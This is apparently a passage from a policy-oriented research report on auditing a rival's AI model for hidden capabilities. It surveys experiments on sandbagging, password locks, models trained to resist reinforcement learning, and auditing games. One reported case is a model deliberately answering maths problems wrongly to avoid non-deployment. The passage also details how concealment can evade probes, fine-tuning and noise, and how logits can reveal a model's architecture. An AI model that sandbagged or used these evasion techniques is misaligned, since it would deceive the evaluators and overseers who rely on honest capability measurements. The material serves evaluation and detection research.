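Greenblatt and colleagues tried a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the locked model made 640 attempts, and they fine-tuned it on the best 64. After up to 50 rounds, this had recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain mistakes in it. It did much worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. When a locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

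Fifty rounds of 640 attempts make 32,000 attempts. If a locked model succeeds once in a hundred tries, it produces hundreds of successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance of even one success in all 50 rounds is about 3%. A host could therefore defeat this method with a model that always fails, which would not look unusual on hard tasks.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) went further and trained models to resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Some of them kept or improved their performance on other tasks, so checking whether they could still learn something unrelated would not have revealed the resistance. The paper reports that reading the models' reasoning, monitoring only their actions, and adding noise to their weights could each detect the resistance, at least in these simple forms.

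Reinforcement learning on a hard task can also take far more resources than fine-tuning on a few examples, because the model has to make thousands of attempts and each one has to be graded. This takes few resources for short programs, but it would be a large project for a simulated intrusion such as The Last Ones.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no correct answers for training. They add random numbers to a model's weights and test it again. The noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever makes it underperform before it disrupts the skill. They call this grey-box access, since the evaluator changes the weights without seeing them. The host could add the noise itself, which makes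 this one of the least intrusive things an evaluator can request beyond plain queries.

The experiment used about a hundred strengths of noise with five random draws each, and the best score was divided by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models, depending on the model and the test. The models ranged from Microsoft's small Phi-3 models to Mistral Large, and the tests from school science to WMDP. A simple classifier given only this ratio distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy on models left out of its training.

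However, the ratio is a poor measure of how much ability came back, because a tenfold rise from 5% reaches only 50%. Taking the best of several hundred noisy copies also favours those that scored well by chance, which is probably why even honest models' ratios went above 1.

In one test, Mistral Large was not told to underperform, but it found a note among its files saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at maths. It scored 66.6% on 30 school maths problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was answering wrongly on purpose. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30, and neither mentioned the note. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries.

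Noise has worked much less well in later tests. On the eleven password-locked models of Le and colleagues, it recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap. On the Mistral models in the table, it left accuracy below chance, and the circuit-broken ones got almost nothing right. Noise worked better when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly. It raised MMLU scores by 29 points for Qwen3-32B and 24 for Llama-3.3-70B, but by only 9 for Mistral-24B, and it lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by one point.

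Tice and colleagues had reported three-fold and five-fold improvements on two password-locked models. They kept the best draw, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues averaged over five runs, which may explain part of the difference. The locks also differed, and some may be more fragile than others. For now, a score that jumps under noise is a good reason to investigate further, but a score that falls could come from a model that is hiding a capability or from one that isn't. Tice and colleagues also warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks, because a difficult skill may be as fragile as whatever hides it.

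### Changing the activations

Steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*, but Le and colleagues later made it work. They averaged the difference between a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, treated the result as a direction, and measured the model's position along it in each state. While the locked model ran, they set its position to the honest value at up to five layers. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on all eleven models, as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. On the password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 94% and 99%, and on a Gemma model 44%.

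They also found out why earlier steering had failed. When they moved one model gradually from the locked position to the honest one, its accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way and then rose sharply, so steering that stopped short of that threshold did not unlock it.

Results were weaker on longer answers. The method recovered 92% or more of hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code, but 39% in a general one. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform whenever they appeared to be under evaluation. The method recovered at least 95% of the hidden ability after training on multiple-choice questions, but failed in three of four attempts after training on free-form answers.

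Le and colleagues got their examples of honest activations by giving the model the password, which a foreign evaluator would not have. When they estimated the direction without it on one small model, recovery fell to about 28%.

The evaluator would need few honest examples. Two to five pairs were enough, and they could come from a different subject. A direction that the researchers found with school science questions unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But the examples had to come from a model with the same kind of concealment. A direction from a model told to underperform recovered roughly nothing from a model that the researchers had locked by fine-tuning. An evaluating state therefore cannot prepare the direction at home on its own sabotaged model unless it guesses the host's method of concealment.

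Niyigaba and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the password. As a rough stand-in for the honest model, they used the same model with the opening of its answer already written. They then grouped attention heads (the parts of a language model that pass information from one token to another) whose activity varies together, and looked for the heads that lost the most links to the rest of their group when the model underperformed. They used correct demonstrations to train a few numbers that adjust those heads. In the table, this is the only method that scored clearly above chance on all four models. Its scores also varied much less between runs than those of fine-tuning, which varied by up to 17 points on the password-locked models.

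Both methods require the evaluator to read and overwrite activations, which a service that returns only text or log-probabilities does not permit. Neither requires a copy of the weights, so a host could give enough access for both by letting the evaluator run code on the model.

### A host that prepares for the test

Circuit-breaking, unlike most of these locks, was designed to survive an attack, and it is the best evidence so far of what happens when a developer expects fine-tuning. Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken version of one of their models. With the password, it was nearly as accurate as the original, so the ability was still there. Without the password, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the accuracy gap, and changing the activations left the model worse than before. Circuit-breaking scrambles the activations again each time the model runs, so correcting them at one point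 does not fix what happens later in the network.

Results on the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* also show that multiple-choice scores can overstate what a method has elicited. When Le and colleagues changed the model's activations and looked only at which answer letter it preferred, they seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When they let it write freely, most of the text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers lowered the figure to 35%.

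In the table, fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken base model to 55% or more but left the circuit-broken instruct model close to chance. How well the defence works therefore depends a good deal on the model and on how its developer applied it. Greenblatt and colleagues name another possible defence, building models that lose a dangerous ability when someone trains them further, but they did not test it. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about networks that gradient training cannot change is the limiting case of resistance to fine-tuning.

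When a model still fails after fine-tuning, the evaluator should probably lower its estimate of the model's ability a lot if the host had no chance to prepare the model, and much less if the host had months. It would help the evaluator to keep its methods secret, because the host would then have to defend against all of them, and no lock in these experiments has resisted every method on every model.

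### Planted concealment and the real thing

Nobody knows how closely these models resemble one that a state has prepared to deceive a rival, or one that underperforms of its own accord. There are good reasons to think real concealment would be harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these reasons with very small models. When they trained the lock in from the beginning instead of adding it to a finished model, unlocking took two to four times as much data. That was still not much data, but the models had only a toy task, applying simple functions to short strings of numbers.

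They also suspect that their method makes the hidden skill unusually easy to find, because they trained the model to do the task well before locking it. A naturally hidden ability might be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals.

Real concealment could also be easier to catch. Mistral Large wrote down its reason for answering wrongly, so any evaluator who could read its reasoning would have noticed, whereas a password-locked model has no such reasoning to read. A host would also have to hide the ability without damaging the model for its intended users, and would not know in advance which tests the rival would run. The researchers who built these models had only one task to hide and knew how they would measure success.

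The hidden abilities were modest, mostly answering multiple-choice questions, writing short programs or doing school maths, in models with at most about 120 billion parameters. One correct demonstration can unlock the ability to write a short program, but that is weak evidence that it would unlock the ability to carry out a long attack. Greenblatt and colleagues also limit their claims to abilities that some prompt could bring out, so their results don't estimate what the same model could do with better tools.

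## Audits of the same model by teams with different access

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models hid an ability, but an evaluator facing a rival's model does not know whether the host has hidden anything. A blind audit, also called an auditing game, is closer to the evaluator's position. One team trains a secret into a model, and a second team has to find it with a fixed set of tools and level of access before a deadline. Because the first team knows the secret, the organisers can check the auditors' conclusions. They can also repeat the audit with more access to see whether the auditors do better.

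Many of these studies follow an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025 and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams and one model, the result can't show whether a team succeeded because of its access, its skill or luck, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed.

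### Searching for a goal or a fact

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and passed if any was right.

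With chat alone, the auditor passed 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. One makes the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0%), another makes it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third writes the opening of the model's answer for it (51.6%). For each tool, a second AI model generated many varied prompts. When the auditor wrote the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than chat, so the improvement came from using the second model to generate prompts.

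Five other tools read or changed the model's activations. They helped only on the easiest group, the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Raw text completion reached 86.6% on the same group. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the five tools averaged almost 4 points worse than chat. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

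Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. When asking directly about the instruction or the gender, the auditor could uncover the secret more than 90% of the time by writing the start of the model's answer, or of the user's reply, and letting the model continue. Tools that read activations also helped in those two cases, but less. No method did well on the secret word.

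Activations were more useful when the model was answering ordinary questions. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret internally, leaving little to find in its activations. An evaluator who can read activations should therefore record them while the model does a task that requires the hidden knowledge.

An earlier draft of Cywiński and colleagues' paper reported much better results for the activation tools on the secret word. All of that model's training data related to the secret, which skewed its activations and made the secret unrealistically easy to read. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat, the tools' advantage disappeared. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly warns that the results of auditing games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the secret in, and may not carry over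 to behaviours that arise naturally.

Techniques that get a model to talk about its secret depend on the model telling the truth. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten facts about a case. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage the auditor predicted correctly for each way the researchers had trained the models to explain themselves.

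| What the auditor had | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanation, prompted with "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also the best gradient-based tool | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully and made results worse when it did not. Gradient-based tools, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, helped in all three cases, but only by 3 to 6 points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues warn that a white-box tool can seem valuable merely because researchers compared it with poor prompting.

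Queries alone can be enough to find a flaw when the model is simple and the flaw is common. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit small models that predict how stroke patients will fare from 25 clinical variables. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Access to the weights of two of the models hardly improved the accuracy of its descriptions of them. But even the flaws confined to a subgroup affected 6% to 13% of patients, so a modest number of queries would reveal them. The same number would not reveal a flaw triggered only by a secret password. The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, although most of the failed reports described real but small effects.

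### Catching a model that underperforms

AISI's sandbagging game, which Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, is the closest match to a foreign evaluator's problem. One team prepared five models. Two had password locks that covered some or all of the tests. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. The auditors had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests.

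In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read outputs, try prompts and apply probes to the activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger. An answer counted as correct if they gave a sandbagger at least 90% or an honest model no more than 50%.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
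|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperforms on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | underperforms only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | honest, a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right about one model in five, and they had concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to hide its abilities by matching a weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like that model's genuine ones. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than it raised those of some honest models.

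They also suspected Yew because its size had led them to expect it to perform better. Yew was a copy of the honest model they had been given for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. An evaluating state that expects a rival's model to be strong could make the same mistake and treat ordinary weakness as concealment.

The probes for signs of deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But double negatives also triggered them in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors couldn't correct for this. The auditors' baseline, a small and unrepresentative set of ordinary conversations, wrongly raised suspicion of Maple. They largely ignored the probes because they couldn't confirm what the probes were detecting.

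Training on a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply on several tests, which exposed it as hiding ability. Training also led the auditors to clear Oak. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, and they took its lack of improvement after training on other tasks as a sign of honesty. The researchers found afterwards that one demonstration from the puzzles would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. A host could likewise have a model hide only its exploit-writing ability, and an evaluator who fine-tuned it on general programming might find nothing.

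The 35-point rise was misleading, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Training had either taught Oak something or drawn out skill that the password did not. Baobab was hiding nothing, but it also gained 10 points on difficult science questions after one demonstration, and the auditors continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

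The two phases do not cleanly compare access levels, because the same people audited the same five models twice. The scoring rule rewarded extreme probabilities, so the auditors probably gave more extreme ones than they believed. The game was also too easy, because the first team could not train its models to defeat probes, which a host with enough notice could do.

Auditors have done much better against weaker concealment. In a 40-hour trial game, the sandbaggers had learned from a model instructed to underperform, and the honest models had no odd habits. By reading transcripts and trying prompts, the auditors identified one of the two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other and accused no honest model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that a person working with an automated auditor caught all three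 models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### What a probe can establish

To build a probe, the evaluator collects "yes" examples, which have the property in question, and "no" examples, which lack it, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability:

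p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the "yes" examples and 0 for the "no" examples. The auditors in the sandbagging game trained theirs on true and false statements that came after an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. This requires activations, which a host can supply without handing over the model's weights.

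An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output copies only the third unit. A probe on the first unit would recover i + j perfectly, yet the network would give the same answers if that unit were deleted.

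*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that changing many of the internal features a probe relies on altered the probe's reading but did not change the language model's true-or-false answers, while changing a smaller set of features affected both. To show that a model uses some information, an evaluator therefore has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which requires more access than reading the activations.

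A model may contain knowledge that its users cannot get from it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse was, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

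In such a case, someone who doesn't know the answer cannot use the probe to find it, because the true answer never appears among the candidates. An evaluator who counted these facts as part of the model's capability would overstate what the host's staff could get from it. The staff could still get some of the hidden knowledge, since using the probe to pick the best of many sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answers.

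A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The deception probes on Oak gave no higher readings when Oak was underperforming than when it had its password. Experiments that change the activations can mislead too. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model that stores two copies of the same information and uses only one. If the probe has learned to read the unused copy, changing that copy does not affect the model's behaviour, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model does not use the information.

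None of these probes measured a capability. The ability to attack a browser involves many steps and is hard to reduce to a yes-or-no label on an input. A deception probe could provide evidence that Kimi K3's score of zero on ExploitBench understated its ability, but it could not show by how much. It would be most useful for deciding which failed tests are worth following up with fine-tuning.

### From secrets to capabilities

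Black-box tools beat white-box tools in AuditBench and in most of the tests by Cywiński and colleagues. Both studies compared asking a model questions with reading or adjusting its activations, and the auditors could not fine-tune the model in either one. Fine-tuning was the method that worked in the sandbagging game, so the two studies are poor evidence that queries are enough to measure a capability.

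The secrets also differed in kind from an ability such as writing exploits. One sentence of a model's output can reveal a hidden word or loyalty, but an evaluator who reads that the model can write exploits still needs to see a working one to know how good that ability is.

Unlike an evaluator testing for a particular capability, the auditors in AuditBench did not know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a guess was much easier than thinking of the right one. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the auditor still asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. White-box tools might therefore do better when the evaluator starts with a specific question.

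Some of the failures came from how the auditor used its tools. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A tool that pushed activations towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which gave the auditor false leads and cut its success rate to 22.3%. But more effort may not fix this. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and 78 experiments trying to improve on their best gradient-based tool, and it gained only 1 or 2 points.

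An evaluating state could reasonably ask first to write the start of the model's answer, and to have the model generate the user's side of a conversation and continue raw text. This access exposes no activations or weights, though an ordinary chat service may not allow it. If the model still fails a task, the evaluator should next ask to fine-tune it on that task, with enough time to do so for every capability that matters.

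## Measurements from log-probabilities and logits

A host that lets a rival query its model could also return the log-probabilities or logits used to select each word. This is a smaller concession than allowing fine-tuning. It lets an evaluator learn from one query some things that would otherwise take thousands, but it can also reveal part of the model's design.

### From scores to probabilities

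At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −4. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.02, which add up to 10.13, so the probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.2%. A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus the natural logarithm of that sum. Here the log-probabilities are about −0.3, −1.3 and −6.3. The model usually picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

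A service may return only the text, add the log-probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens at each step, or return the full vector, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) describes the typical commercial service as returning text without probabilities. An evaluating state that wants these numbers will therefore usually have to ask the host for them.

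### Reading a probability instead of sampling

An evaluator who relies on sampling needs about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing an answer with a probability of 0.001, by the 3/n rule, and about 100,000 to measure its rate to within roughly 10%. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can write the answer after the question, run the model over the whole text once and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A total of −6.9 means a probability of 0.001. This requires the service to return log-probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, not just for tokens that the model generates.

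Log-probabilities help most on tests with short answers. A single sampled answer to a multiple-choice question shows only whether the model got it right, while one reading of the log-probabilities shows whether it gave the correct letter a probability of 40% or 2%.

However, a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability that the model answers correctly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a sentence that explains how to make a poisonous gas. The same instructions in a different word order are just as correct, but the first sentence's probability doesn't include them.

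The bound is useless for long answers. Suppose a working exploit is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The probability of that exact text is about 10^−46, even if nearly everything the model writes is a working exploit. Jones and colleagues partly avoided the problem by writing the opening of the answer themselves and reading the probability of the one word that reveals the secret, a method that works for a fact but not for a program.

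Reasoning models cause another difficulty, because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on what they wrote. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

Nobody can compute this sum over all possible chains of reasoning. The log-probabilities at the end of one chain give the probability of an answer for that chain alone, which will often be close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already settled the answer. The evaluator still has to sample many chains, and the log-probabilities only save sampling the final answer. On tasks such as The Last Ones, where the model reacts to what its tools return, log-probabilities add almost no information beyond a count of successes.

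Log-probabilities and logits also do not expose a model that hides its ability well. If a model copies a weaker model's probabilities, as one did in AISI's sandbagging game, the evaluator gets the weaker model's result.

### Estimating rare outputs

An evaluator can try only some of the prompts that the host's staff might use. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to test a small set of prompts and forecast how well the best prompt in a much larger set will work. They begin with the probability that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour. The highest probability among 100,000 prompts will probably be greater than the highest among 1,000, and they estimate how much greater.

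To do this, they convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks the log of the highest p by the same factor. For example, if the highest p is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts, its log has shrunk by a third. The forecast for the highest p is then about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

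Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get Anthropic's models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 prompts for each. The forecast for the best prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast the best of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

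They also found that someone who keeps trying can be very likely to get the instructions even when no single prompt works often.

Most of these figures concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which an evaluator can get from a single reading of the log-probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues instead counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, which required sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, about a million in all. The method still correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the best prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time.

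The forecast assumes that the test prompts resemble those people will later use. A foreign evaluator cannot rely on this assumption, because the host's engineers would probably write better prompts and the forecast cannot detect a secret password.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate much smaller probabilities. They drew random inputs from a fixed distribution, such as strings of English words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Their models had only one, two or four layers. They chose tokens that were the top choice for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

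The two best-performing methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it would be by chance, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Both methods use gradients, so an evaluator with only logits could not run them.

Another method uses the activation from which the model computes its logits. It splits the activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run, so 65,536 runs yield over four billion artificial samples. This was less accurate than searching but more accurate than plain sampling. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. It needs only logits, but it barely improved on plain sampling.

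An evaluator who received full logit vectors could probably also run the method that splits the activation, because the logits are a fixed linear function of that activation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in this approach because it does not depend on finding an input that produces the output in question. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but an evaluator can easily estimate how often that hash appears by treating the output as random.

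Their experiments cover only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent, which is far from a working exploit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a sampling method that runs on the activations of trained models. It also aims to estimate how common a rare output is, rather than to find an example of one.

### What logits reveal about the architecture

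An evaluator can work out a model's hidden width from its full logit vectors. The hidden width is the number of values in the activation from which the model computes its logits. In Wu and Hilton's models, the width is 512 and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens. Each model multiplies the 512 values by a fixed matrix with 512 rows and 48,262 columns, so every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same 512 rows. All the vectors therefore lie in the same 512-dimensional space.

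An evaluator can find this number by collecting the vectors for, say, 600 different prompts and counting how many are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The count rises by one with each prompt until it stops at 512. Rounding adds small errors to the vectors, so in practice the evaluator looks for the point where the remaining variation drops to almost nothing. Full vectors of log-probabilities work nearly as well, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a vector, which adds at most one dimension.

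Carlini and colleagues used this fact to build an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recover the hidden width and then the matrix itself. They first assume that the attacker sees every token's logit, and later relax this assumption. The matrix is a small part of a model (about 25 million numbers in Wu and Hilton's case). The number of prompts needed to find the width is only slightly larger than the width, so a few thousand would be enough for a model several thousand values wide.

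Charnock and colleagues class the hidden width as sensitive intellectual property. It is only one design choice, and it does not give the number of layers or the total number of parameters, so a host might well agree to reveal it in exchange for a more credible evaluation. Full vectors are also useful for training a copy of the model, which is a more serious risk to the host.

A host can avoid most of this drawback by scoring the evaluator's text and withholding the full vectors, because measuring the probability of an answer takes only one number per token of the answer. An evaluator could still work out the model's width from single readings, but would need log-probabilities for slightly more tokens than the width, after each of slightly more prompts than the width. That is about 260,000 readings for a width of 512 and about 17 million for a width of 4,096. A limit on the number of queries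 would prevent this without interfering with an ordinary capability test.

### Estimating a model's size from its answers

An evaluator can learn something about a model's size even from a service that returns only text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the idea that a model has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, because it cannot work the fact out, and that storing facts takes parameters.

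Li put 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and later dropped 89 flawed questions. The score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li used this relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. As a check, Li estimated the size of each of the 93 models from the other 92. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

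The estimates for the largest secret models are much less reliable. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked this figure in a post on the forum LessWrong. By Li's account, they found that the code did not score the answers as the paper described, and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. In reply, Li listed other scoring methods that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 2.6 to 7.8 trillion, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper has no penalty and gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li discloses that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction.

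Refusals distort the results as well, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge. Li's estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the fall to the later versions refusing far more often, not to the models shrinking. Scores rise 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so refusals that lower a model's score by 10 points make it look about four times smaller.

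Nikolić uses famous texts instead of obscure facts, giving a model fragments of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and measuring how often it correctly predicts the next word. Larger models have memorised more of these texts. One estimate of a model's size takes 123,000 prompts, or a few million input tokens.

Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 models and then tested it on 16 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the method gives only a lower bound on size. In the tests, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the makers of Kimi K3, the bound was 405 billion parameters, while the true size is a trillion.

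The table compares the two methods on four models whose sizes are secret, in billions of parameters.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate | Li's 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 1,600 | 503–5,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 766 | 240–2,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 1,100 | 334–3,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 2,200 | 677–6,900 |

The results are consistent, but Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4.1 is a twentieth of Li's estimate. Both methods are too coarse to do much more than distinguish a model with tens of billions of parameters from one with trillions.

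### What size implies about capability

A model's size largely determines how much memory and computing power it takes to run, so an evaluating state that knew the size could estimate how many copies a rival's chips could run. Size also limits how many facts a model can store.

Size is a much weaker predictor of skill, because developers keep learning to fit more skill into smaller models. Li compared scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, for 30 models of known size. Size explained 52% of the variation in these scores, compared with 90% for Li's own questions on the same models. Among models of equal size, GPQA scores rose by about two points a month. Knowing the exact parameter count of Kimi K3 would therefore not be enough to determine whether it can write a browser exploit.

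Li's questions can also help show whether two models are related, which may matter more to an evaluator. When two unrelated models both get an obscure fact wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both got wrong, while the typical figure for models from different companies was zero. The figure was below 10% between each version and the next from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which Li takes as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model each time. An evaluating state could use this comparison to judge whether its tests of a rival's earlier model still apply to the new version. The comparisons within a company's line of models rest on only 7 to 71 shared errors, so they are suggestive at best.

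### When the host alters the numbers

The host of a model can change the log-probabilities before sending them, but an evaluator can check them against the model's output. If the host reports a probability of 30% for a token, the token should appear in about 300 of 1,000 samples, give or take 30.

The check takes more samples as the probability falls. Suppose the true probability of an answer is one in a thousand and the host reports one in a million. Seeing the answer even once would be strong evidence that the host had lied, but the evaluator would need as many samples to see it as they would have needed without log-probabilities. Log-probabilities therefore save work only if the evaluator trusts the host or checks a random selection of them. A random check could deter a host that does not know which numbers the evaluator will test and would lose all credibility if caught.

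The host could also change the model's output to match the false numbers by lowering the logits of certain tokens before the softmax. The text and the log-probabilities would then agree, and the evaluator would unknowingly test a weakened model. Access to full logit vectors would make this harder to hide. The model's width limits how many dimensions these vectors span, and lowering one token's logit generally adds one. Developers usually choose round numbers such as 4,096 for the width, so an evaluator who counted 4,097 dimensions would have reason to ask why. If the host edited the final matrix instead, the count would not change.

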